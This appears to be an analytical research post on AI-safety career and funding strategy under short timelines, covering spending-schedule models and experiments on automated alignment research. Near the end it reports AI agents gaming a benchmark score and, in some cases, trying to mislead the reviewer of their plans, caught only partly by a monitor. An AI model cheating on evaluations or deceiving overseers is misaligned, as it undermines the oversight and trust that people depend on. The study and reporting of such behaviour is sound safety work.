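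Benson-Tilsen's case for slow projects is strongest for readers who share his view that today's researchers can't solve alignment. Someone who thinks existing methods have a fair chance of aligning an AGI built in 2030 gives up much more by turning to a forty-year project. His advice also assumes that people who can't help within five years can only do slow work. A student who can't finish a safety project by 2031 might still persuade an engineer to start one this year, or help pay for it.

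## Funding: paying for research now or saving for later

A donor can pay a trained researcher, pay for outreach, or save the money for later. A donor who gives nothing in 2027 can give that money in 2028, with interest, but a researcher can't save up working time this way.

The delay before a research grant has an effect can be short. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work and makes small grants, decides on its fastest grants in five days on average, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, decides on applications for training programmes within three months. The Survival and Flourishing Fund closed its main 2026 round in April and published its recommendations at the end of September. A grantee may then need a few months to hire somebody, so L for a research grant runs from a few weeks to about a year.

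### Giving or retraining

An experienced researcher's own work has about the same delay as a research grant. If L is the same for both, so is P(T > L), and a forecast changes their value by the same factor. An experienced researcher's choice between doing research and earning money to fund it therefore depends on how much they could give and how good they are compared with the person their gift would employ, rather than on timelines.

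Timelines matter a great deal to someone who would have to retrain. Suppose a software engineer can give $100,000 a year, a year of research costs $200,000, and the engineer would need five years of training to do research of the same quality. Giving pays for g = 0.5 research-years every year until AGI arrives. Retraining yields nothing for L years and one research-year a year after that. The two come out equal when

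$$T = \frac{L}{1-g}$$

which is ten years here. If AGI arrives sooner, giving was the better choice, and if it arrives within five years, retraining achieves nothing at all. An engineer who can retrain in one year should do so unless AGI is less than two years away. Someone rich enough to pay for a full research-year every year (g = 1) never does better by retraining, unless they would be an unusually good researcher.

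These calculations assume that the money adds a researcher to the field. If every good researcher already has a salary, a gift may only move a researcher between employers, and g is then close to zero. Even so, giving is no worse than retraining when T is shorter than the training. In 2025 the research institute FAR.AI raised commitments of more than $30 million, partly to enlarge its technical team (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*). Gifts like these can put trained people to work within months, if the institute can find people to hire.

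### A year's interest against a year's risk

A donor who invests a gift for a year at a return r has (1 + r) times as much to give, but the later gift is worthless if AGI arrives in the meantime. If AGI has the same chance h of arriving every year, waiting pays when

$$(1+r)(1-h) > 1$$

With a return of 8.5% a year, roughly the historical average for the American stock market, waiting is better than giving now only if h is below about 7.8%, which corresponds to a median more than eight and a half years away. Ord's forecast implies a chance of about 3.5% a year for the first three years and about 6% a year for the next nine, so a donor who shares it gains slightly by waiting. The distribution Kokotajlo held in March implies about 11% a year until early 2029, so a donor who shares it should give now.

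This rule doesn't account for changes in how useful research is or for limits on how quickly a field can grow. If research becomes 8% more useful each year as AGI approaches, as in the rough estimate based on Ord's essay, waiting is better as long as the yearly risk is below about 15%. But a field can't spend ten years' money well in one year, and donors who save until AGI looks close may find too few people to hire.

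### Cook and Corlouer's model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) builds a much fuller model, which includes this limit on how fast money can do good. It treats all the money set aside for AI risk as belonging to one funder. Each year the funder spends some of it to build up research and some to build up influence, and invests the rest. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers, and safe AI models that the funder's side controls. Influence is the degree of control over how companies develop AGI, through personal contacts or policy. Outreach has no category of its own, because training a researcher adds to research and persuading an AI developer adds to influence.

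Three equations describe how money M, research R and influence I change over time, where a dot means the rate of change per year:

$$\dot M = r(t)\,M - x_R - x_I$$

$$\dot R = x_R^{\eta_R}\,R^{\alpha_R} + \lambda_R R$$

$$\dot I = x_I^{\eta_I}\,I^{\alpha_I}\,c(t) + \lambda_I I$$

In the model, the funder starts with $4 billion. This money grows at a rate r(t), which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%, and shrinks by what the funder spends on research (x_R) and influence (x_I).

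The exponents η set how quickly returns diminish. The guessed values are 0.3 for research and 0.2 for influence, so doubling a year's spending adds only 23% to that year's progress in research and 15% in influence. The main reason not to save everything for the end is that spending $100 million on research in a single year adds about four units of research, whereas spending $10 million a year for ten years adds about twenty.

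The exponents α set whether having more of a stock makes it easier or harder to add to. In the model, existing research has no effect on the growth of research (α_R = 0), while existing influence makes further influence easier to gain (α_I = 0.3). The λ terms are negative because both stocks go out of date. Influence loses half its value in 2.8 years, as new companies overtake those the funder had built relationships with. Research loses 3% a year. That figure is based partly on a guess that 1–30% of research on current language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050, but the calculation spreads the loss over 38 years when 2050 was 28 years away. Over 28 years, the same guess gives a loss of 4–16% a year, which would make early research somewhat less attractive on a long timeline.

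Finally, c(t) represents how influence gets more expensive as more people compete for it. Its estimated value falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02, when influence costs fifty times as much as in 2015.

Research and influence combine into preparedness, S, through a standard formula from economics:

$$S = \left(\gamma R^{\rho} + (1-\gamma) I^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here γ is the relative importance of research, and ρ sets how well one stock can replace the other. At ρ = 1 the funder could do without either. They chose 0.3, on the view that AI safety is mainly a technical problem but that nobody can solve it in practice without influencing the developers. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is an S-shaped function of preparedness, and the funder maximises that chance averaged over the timeline p(t):

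$$Q(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l(S-S_0)}} \qquad U = \int_0^\infty Q(t)\,p(t)\,e^{-dt}\,dt$$

The constants l and S₀ represent how hard the problem is. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, accounts for other catastrophes that would make the work pointless. U has the same form as the expected-value sum in Ord's book example, except that V(t) now comes from a model of what money can buy.

The model can also include a "fire alarm", an event revealing that AGI is a known, short time away. The funder then spends a fraction f of the remaining money evenly over the warning period. The modelers guessed that the warning would last half a year, the lead that a cautious company might have over a less cautious one, and that the funder could spend only a tenth of the remaining money in that time. They expected last-minute research money to do very little, because only a few people inside the leading company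 would have the access to do useful work. Their main results assume no alarm.

### What the model recommends

No formula gives the best spending schedule, so a computer searches for it. The table shows combined spending on research and influence, averaged over 2022–2030, and how much higher U is than for a funder who spends 2% a year on each. If AGI had arrived immediately, the chance of success would have been 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. Where the post's text gives two figures, the table includes both.

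| Median for AGI | Difficulty | Best spending rate, % of capital a year | Gain over 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Easy | 25 | 37.6% |
| 2030 | Medium | 30 | 39.3% |
| 2030 | Hard | 35 | 12.3% |
| 2040 | Easy | 18 | 18.4% |
| 2040 | Medium | 12 | 14.9% |
| 2040 | Hard | 6–8 | 5.9% |
| 2050 | Easy | 15 | 11.8% |
| 2050 | Medium | 10 | 12.0% |
| 2050 | Hard | 5–9 | 1.6% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. For example, Open Philanthropy spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. It had about $17.8 billion, and Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of that was for AI.

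The best schedule was also 5–15% better than spending only the interest. These are relative gains, so a 15% gain raises a 30% chance of success to 34.5%. With the default inputs, starting with 10% more money raises U by about 5%, and starting with 50% more raises it by 22%. Choosing the best schedule over spending only the interest therefore raises U about as much as starting with 10–35% more money.

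The model dates from 2022, when a 2030 median was eight years away. Eight years from the end of 2026 is 2034, which falls between the Metaculus forecast of 2032 for the first general AI system and Ord's median of 2038. Under either forecast, the model implies spending well above 5% a year. The table does not cover people who expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

With a 2030 median, a harder problem calls for faster spending, but with later medians it usually calls for slower spending. The S-shaped curve probably explains the difference. On a hard problem, the funder starts on the flat part of the curve, where a little more preparedness barely helps, and needs a lot of money to reach the steep part. A funder with decades left can save up that money, but one with eight years can't and does best by spending early on what it can still afford.

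The recommended spending rate also depends on how fast capital grows. If capital grows at 20% a year, a funder can spend 12% a year and still get richer. If it grows at only 5%, the model recommends spending less, though still more than funders were spending at the time. The best spending rate was higher both for highly parallel research and for what the modelers call highly serial research, which gets more expensive as it accumulates. They couldn't fully explain the result for serial research. Their serial setting also doesn't capture a ten-step proof in which each step takes two years regardless of funding, because in the model more money always makes research at least a little faster.

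About a month after publication, Cook added a version that treats nearly every input as uncertain. In it, a funder who had to choose one permanent spending rate would do best at 4–6% a year, while one who could change the rate in 2030 would do best to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. This recommendation is more robust than any single result in the table because it doesn't require knowing how hard the problem is or when AGI will arrive, but Cook ran few samples.

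The main model assumes that capital grows smoothly, which leaves out the risk of a sudden large loss. Less than three weeks after the post appeared, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. His wealth made up $17 billion of the $32.3 billion that the starting estimate assumed effective altruism had. Capital can fall in the version of the model with uncertain inputs, but a donor whose savings are in one company can lose nearly everything.

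### Dickens's slower schedule

In an earlier and simpler model by Michael Dickens, the best spending rates are much lower. The donor decides once a decade how much to spend on AI safety research and invests the rest in the market. The amount of research needed and the arrival date of AGI are both uncertain, so each follows a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail. If the donor hasn't funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, everybody dies. If there has been enough, the donor can spend the remaining money on the good things that then become possible, and the donor's welfare is the logarithm of that sum.

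With a median AI timeline of 2050, the best plan is to spend little or nothing at first, about 3% a year starting a few decades before the median, and less after it. With a median 100 years away, the donor waits fifty years and then spends about 1% a year. With a median ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% after that. The best rate never exceeds 5% in any of these cases, and 5% is the lowest figure that Cook and Corlouer recommend.

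In both models, the best spending rate is higher when AGI is closer. The rates differ mainly because of two assumptions. One is that Dickens's donor values the money left over after AGI, so every dollar spent on research has a cost even if it helps. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value and the recommended spending was much higher, in some cases all the remaining money in one decade. One reader thought it odd that the donor could spend on other causes only after AGI, and suggested setting aside a separate sum for AI safety. That would make the model similar to the earlier draft and to Cook and Corlouer's model, in which the funder cares only about AGI going well.

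The other assumption is that money turns into research instantly and at any scale. A donor who could buy a decade's research in an afternoon would lose little by waiting. Under Cook and Corlouer's assumption of diminishing returns, spending that fast would waste most of the money. They also include influence, which gets more expensive every year and so rewards early spending. Their assumptions seem closer to the truth on both points, since institutes take time to hire and governments get harder to influence once every company has lobbyists. Whether leftover money matters depends on what the world is like after AGI, which nobody knows.

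Another reader asked how the model would apply to labour instead of money, since AI safety seemed shorter of labour than of funds. Dickens first answered that nobody can save labour for later, but then accepted that recruiting resembles investing, because it uses some labour now to have more later. He ran the model with 1% of the labour that AI safety would need, a 20% annual return on recruiting, and a median timeline of 2050. In the optimal plan, all labour went to recruiting until 2050, and about 30% of each decade's labour went to research after that.

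That is an extreme answer to Christiano's 2011 question, and most of it comes from the inputs. Growing from 1% to 100% at 20% a year takes about 25 years, so in nearly every case where AGI arrives before the late 2040s, the research would fall short whatever anyone did, and those cases have almost no effect on the model's answer. Dickens wasn't sure that he had represented labour correctly. The model also assumes that recruiting returns 20% a year for decades, much more than effective altruism achieved once its growth had slowed to about 10%.

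### Objections to spending faster

Cook and Corlouer also tried an alternative model, in which the funder has a stock of things that grow, such as people, skills, trust and money, and "crunches" it into direct work that is useful immediately but soon goes out of date. The funder should at first crunch at most about 3% of the stock a year if the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, and between 5% and 10% if it is 2030. The heaviest crunching begins after the most likely date for AGI. One reader found this so counterintuitive that it might count against the whole model.

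They explained that waiting makes sense as long as the stock grows faster than the probability of AGI arriving in a given year declines. If the stock grows by 20% a year and that probability falls by 10% a year, the funder gains by waiting. The result is also less strange than it sounds, because spending that begins after the most likely year for AGI may still begin years before the median. On a log-normal curve with a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 and 75% by 2060, the most likely year is about 2027.

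A bigger problem is that the curve starts at zero, so the model gives AGI very little chance of arriving in the next few years. Cook and Corlouer say that a substantial chance of AGI in those years would justify more spending at the start, and several forecasts from 2026 do give AGI a substantial chance of arriving that soon.

A reader who had modelled the question differently objected to the assumption of a single funder. With several funders, each should respond to what the others will do, and the problem becomes a game that quickly gets too complicated to solve. If one funder knows that another will give heavily in 2028, it should give more in 2026, because 2028 will already have plenty of money. Cook replied that people who fund work on AI risk share a goal, so treating them as one funder was close enough. The project had begun with the narrower question of how to fund work to prevent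 AI from causing vast suffering, which did have only one large funder.

The same reader found mistakes large enough to make the numbers unreliable. One made the value of spending after the fire alarm depend on the unit of money. With an exponent of 0.05 after the alarm and 0.3 before it, $500 million is worth less after the alarm when measured in millions (1.4 compared with 6.5) but more when measured in billions (0.97 compared with 0.81). Cook replied that the main results include no spending after an alarm and use millions, where the error doesn't reverse the intended effect.

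The fire alarm results are still in doubt. The post reports that being able to spend a tenth of the money during a six-month warning raises U by 36%, and that an alarm is a reason to spend more beforehand. Cook later wrote that good opportunities after an alarm would probably make the main spending rates too high, which is a reason to spend less beforehand.

Another reader couldn't decide whether a gain of up to 35% was a simple way to increase everyone's impact or small compared with other mistakes that funders make. The reader also suspected that so much extra spending would do harm, because effective altruism might get a reputation for wasting money or because funders might already be paying for everything that seemed worthwhile. The equations assume that there is always another project slightly worse than the last, so they can't represent running out of good ones. Cook and Corlouer thought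 that one of the model's most serious limitations, especially for people with long timelines, was how poorly it represents research done by everyone else. If universities and companies will solve the problem anyway, it hardly matters when the funder spends.

The objections weaken the case for the exact rates more than the case for a rate above 3%. Every rate in the table is above 3%, and so is the range from the version with uncertain inputs. But someone who cares about money left over after AGI, or who thinks good projects are about to run out, could reasonably stay near 3%.

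### The money in 2026

Funders have since sped up a great deal. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It says it is giving more and deciding faster partly because transformative AI may arrive soon. The following estimates come from Manifund, itself a small funder, which updated them on 1 November.

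| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
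| Six smaller funders | about $32 million | about $93 million |

The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion, but the real increase is smaller because Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and some money is counted twice when funders give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. Even so, Coefficient's $1 billion for catastrophic risks is about as much as it directed to all causes in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

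Much more money may come from the seven co-founders of the AI company Anthropic, who have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, or about $37.8 billion at the company's February valuation. Five per cent of that is $1.9 billion, about as much as all the funders in the table expect to give this year. So whether the field now spends the minimum that Cook and Corlouer recommended depends on whether these pledges count as its capital. The pledges aren't legally binding, the founders need to be able to sell their shares, and much of the money may go to other causes.

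Early gifts are more valuable when much more money will arrive later, because each dollar does more good while funding is scarce. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* adds that large donors mostly give to established organisations, which exist only because somebody gave them a small amount years earlier. It cites an argument that the next 12–18 months will largely decide whether the field grows big enough in time. It also points to Coefficient, which raised its 2026 commitment to the global health charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects more funding later.

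The expected wave of funding may never come. After FTX promised large sums in 2022, people left well-paid jobs to start AI safety organisations, and then the money disappeared. One person recalling this in 2026 guessed that perhaps hundreds had made costly decisions because of the promise. If later money fails to arrive, the founder of a new organisation could lose a career, but a donor who gave early loses nothing, because money like theirs is then even scarcer.

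### Is money or talent scarcer?

Coefficient Giving has described AI safety as short of both money and people to fund. In October 2025, its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argued that many organisations could make good use of more money. Two months later, Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its AI governance and policy team, reported in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025) that funders get no promising applications for most of the activities they would like to support, such as policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how AI models should behave. In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered new organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million, and told founders that it considered talent the most important constraint.

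A third shortage, of people who decide on grants, helps to reconcile the two. By one estimate, only 30 to 60 people seriously evaluate AI safety grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* claims that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this money is held up because there are so few advisers. Applications alone don't solve this, because a funder that wants to fill a gap often has to think of the project, find a founder and persuade that person to start. This takes far more staff time than reading proposals, as *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* explains.

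The best evidence for this shortage comes from Coefficient's technical safety team. When the team tripled in size, its yearly grants rose from $40 million to over $140 million, and a colleague judged that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. If that is right, good projects had gone without money in 2024 while Coefficient had money to spend. But this is Coefficient's judgement of its own grants, which few outsiders can check, and it made the claim while trying to hire.

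Some areas are still short of money. A $1 million round for small projects in 2026 drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money covered only 33. The foundation behind most of Coefficient's giving can't support political campaigns and can do little for lobbying, so political advocacy also depends on other donors. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar its main funder spends on AI safety. A small donor can therefore still do a lot in 2026, but probably not by adding to a large institute's budget. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent for research, tripling spending cuts the value of one more dollar by more than half.

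The shortage of experienced people makes this a poor time for a good researcher to leave research to earn and give, whatever their timeline. It also makes grantmaking attractive to people with short timelines who know the field well. At $200,000 per research-year, a new grantmaker who gets $10 million of good research funded a year sooner brings fifty research-years forward. If AGI arrives within the year, that research would otherwise never have happened, whereas on a long timeline most of it would have happened a little later anyway.

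## When AI systems do part of the research

AI may replace a safety researcher well before AGI arrives. AGI has to match people across nearly all cognitive work, but an employer who needs somebody to run training experiments only cares whether AI can do that job. The AI can also be slower than the person. If it needs ten times as many hours but costs a hundredth as much per hour, the employer gets the same work for a tenth of the price.

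How soon AI can do a person's research more cheaply than they can depends on the job. For junior technical work, it may take the two to five years that MATS's interviewees expect, whereas someone who decides which experiments are worth running may have longer. For a few jobs, the change could even come after AGI, for example if a regulator insists that a human sign a safety assessment.

### The payoff with an earlier deadline

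If nobody needs the recruits' work after A, the payoff of a year of outreach in the simplest model falls from k × (T − L) to

$$k \times (A - L)$$

research-years. The break-even horizon is still L + 1/k, but now A has to be later than it, which is a harder condition to meet. Suppose AGI is twelve years away and AI can do the recruits' work in six. With k = 0.3, a year of outreach to engineers (L = 1) yields 1.5 research-years instead of 3.3. A year of outreach to first-year students (L = 8) yields nothing instead of 1.2.

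This assumes that recruits become useless at A, but they might direct AI systems instead. If each then adds m times as much per year as before, recruits who start before A yield

$$k \times \left[(A - L) + m \times (T - A)\right]$$

and recruits who start after A yield k × m × (T − L).

| What a recruit adds per year after A | Engineers, L = 1 | First-year students, L = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (m = 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
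| As much as before (m = 1) | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| Twice as much (m = 2) | 5.1 | 2.4 |

A researcher who directs AI systems might produce ten times as much research, but m would be well below ten, because other researchers would also produce more and the easiest questions would run out. If Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3 for research spending also applies to the total amount of research, a field whose members each produce ten times as much progresses about twice as fast, and one more member adds about twice as much progress as before.

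The engineers have five useful years in any case, and most of the uncertainty is about how much they produce after year six. The whole value of training the students depends on m. Training students might still make sense, but only if it prepares them to direct and check AI research.

### Ten faults with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents tried to fix ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (obeying a disguised harmful request).

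Five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, saw its score and tried again. The agents could read one another's results but couldn't copy answers from a stronger model.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

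$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If the untrained model scored 0.6 and the trained one 0.9, the method closed 75% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each agent tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark doesn't improve. Any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions was rejected.

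The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The methods also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 20%, according to Anthropic.

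Chen and colleagues don't call this a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea without seeing how it scored, while the agents could keep improving theirs. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, so it was probably partly luck. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and motivation, might also have done better than the volunteers.

The experiment still suggests that A is close for this kind of work. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and a researcher $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours therefore cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. The $4 excludes the cost of GPUs. An earlier Anthropic project, published in April as *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), cost more per hour. It studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*,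 the agents in that project recovered 97% of a performance gap in 800 hours with $18,000 of computing, or about $22 an hour. Two human researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. But the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

In the August experiment, agents did about as well in thirty runs where they chose their own direction as in thirty that started from a human idea. However, people had already chosen the faults and the benchmarks, and the agents read the same published human research in both sets of runs.

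In a separate test, an agent running the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment, so the 65% is not all due to the agent. The result is still encouraging for anyone who hopes each generation of AI can help align the next.

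### Two questions without a score

Agents running the same model did much worse when they had no score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them, which is close to safety research. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 for using the model and a separate budget for GPUs. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

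The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the human researchers' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents' AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They left more than half of their budget for using the model unspent.

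Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Another agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions, so the problem wasn't confined to one model. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended questions rather than on improving a known score.

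In both experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 could carry out research. In August it could also tell from the score whether an idea had worked, but on the open-ended questions it had to judge that for itself. A is therefore likely to come sooner for people who improve a number that somebody else has defined than for people who decide what to measure. Cotton-Barratt (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Three types of automated alignment work*. He considers designing and running experiments the most obvious fit for current AI, and treats conceptual research, which includes working out what alignment should aim for and how to measure it, as a separate case.

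### What the companies report about themselves

AI companies see far more automated research than outsiders do, but they choose what to publish. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that AI let them produce four times as much, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

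Staff surveys are weak evidence here. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that a survey of staff who use the models revealed little about the overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that earlier research had shown that well-calibrated answers to questions like these are hard to get.

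OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claimed in September that the company had an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of their own. But more than half of the agents' successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote.

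TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of such tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to serve models to users. Work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

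These figures count tasks, and a company can complete many more tasks without making discoveries much faster. They also don't show whether safety research gains as much as other AI research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not reveal whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether human oversight can keep up. There is some reason to expect safety to gain less. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each test took half an hour. But some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which would make every test of a fix slow and expensive.

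### Can people check the research?

Automated research is of little use if nobody can tell whether it is right. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that such research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if the AI doing the research isn't trying to deceive anyone.

The argument starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about an AI that has real power. Agents trained on these judgements will make mistakes that people tend not to notice, because training rewards whatever looks right to the reviewer. They may also make errors that no human would make, which reviewers won't think to look for. In most sciences a later experiment would expose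 the error, but in alignment it may not be exposed until a dangerous AI has been released.

Combining results is another such task. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of missing the same fault. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in ten million times. But if all ten depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and would miss the fault if it were false, there is at least a 10% chance that they all miss it. AI systems with the same training are especially likely to share assumptions. In the August experiment, 98% of the methods agents proposed for sycophancy used the same basic approach.

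If Bowkis and colleagues are right, people who can judge research will become more valuable as AI produces more of it. One sign of this is that human code review has become the constraint on Anthropic's software work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If checking takes a fifth of a researcher's time and AI does everything else instantly, the researcher can produce at most five times as much. That limit falls to two and a half times if an AI's work takes twice as long to check as a colleague's.

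An experiment that ended in November also suggests that AI reviewers can't yet do the checking alone. On alphaXiv, a platform for discussing research, agents from 35 laboratories wrote 936 papers in twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work. Two AI judges compared 202 of these papers with recent human ones without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that they gave the agents' papers 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour and the human papers 7.00, but rated the human papers slightly higher for novelty and significance. When important criticisms were tested by running the code and comparing the data, however, the main conclusion changed in 77 of 156 cases, according to Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ*. The organisers' report hasn't been peer reviewed, and the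 156 cases may not be typical of the rest, but they are still a good reason to be cautious about the 9.02 score.

AI may get better at judging research too. The AI reviewers in the July experiment raised many of the same problems as the human experts, although they buried the most serious ones among minor complaints. Anthropic also looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a poor choice, and asked its models what they would have done. Another AI judged the best model's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because an AI did the judging and Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the staff. The improvement over five months is stronger evidence of progress, and Anthropic suggests that research taste may be another skill that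 AI lacks at first and then learns.

The objection seems right about 2026 and probably about the next few years, but it helps outreach less than it appears to. Most of this checking requires experienced researchers, and people usually gain that experience in the junior jobs that AI is likely to take first. If one recruit in four becomes good enough to check AI research and then adds four times as much as before, while the other three add nothing, m is only 1 on average. If experts' judgement has the same flaws as everybody else's, adding more experts won't be enough, and somebody will also have to invent better ways of checking.

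### Research that keeps its value

Inventing ways to check AI research is one of the more promising things human researchers can do now, because the work has to come before people rely on the AI. Bowkis and colleagues suggest trying out new methods on questions that are easy for specialists and hard for everyone else. Non-specialists use a method to judge an AI's answer, and a specialist then says whether they judged it correctly. They also propose having an AI hide errors in a collection of papers to see which review methods find them.

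Finding and measuring new faults also remains valuable. Agents need a benchmark to measure their progress, and some faults have none because they were too rare or too mild in earlier models. Chen and colleagues see a natural division of labour: people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the most promising ones. A good benchmark built in 2027 could guide thousands of hours of AI research in 2028.

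Some of this work is urgent because the agents sometimes cheat. In the August experiment, a monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In most of them the agent had rerun an old method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, but in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and an agent that tried harder to hide its cheating might succeed.

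Routine experiments are a worse choice on this view. If AI could do a project in a week in 2029, a researcher who finishes it by hand in 2027 gets the result at most two years earlier, which matters only if somebody uses it in the meantime. Somebody might if AGI arrives in 2028, or if the result helps people decide which AI systems to trust with research. Otherwise the researcher would do better to leave the project to AI and work on something it can't do.

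### Buying research from AI

AI systems that can do research could give donors a new reason to save. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* points out that once an AI can do a job, a donor can employ as many equally skilled copies as they like, without the cost of finding them. Donors would then be much less constrained by how fast a field can spend money well.

Even so, the gain from waiting could be modest. If AI makes research ten times cheaper, everyone else's money also buys ten times as much, so with the same 0.3 exponent a donor's gift adds only about twice as much progress as it would today. Ignoring interest, saving then beats giving now only if the donor has more than a 50% chance of being able to buy trustworthy research before it is too late. If other donors have also saved, and the field spends three times as much that year, the advantage disappears.

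The chance to use AI for research depends on how long it stays good enough to do the work but weak enough for people to control. Forethought expects this window to be short if companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, and thinks a long window is more likely if that happens later and progress is slower afterwards. Someone with very short timelines therefore shouldn't save money in the hope of paying for AI to do research. Donors with longer timelines have a better case for saving, but they are assuming that companies will sell them the AI and that there will be enough chips to run it. In August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted its own researchers to using the model on more secure systems, and outside buyers could face much tighter limits.

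A donor can also buy AI labour now. OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 of it a day in October, according to TechRadar. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, three times the $200,000 assumed earlier for a year of human research. Few independent safety researchers can spend close to that much, so some may have much less AI help than they could use. Paying for it requires no hiring, and an experienced researcher can start using it the same week.

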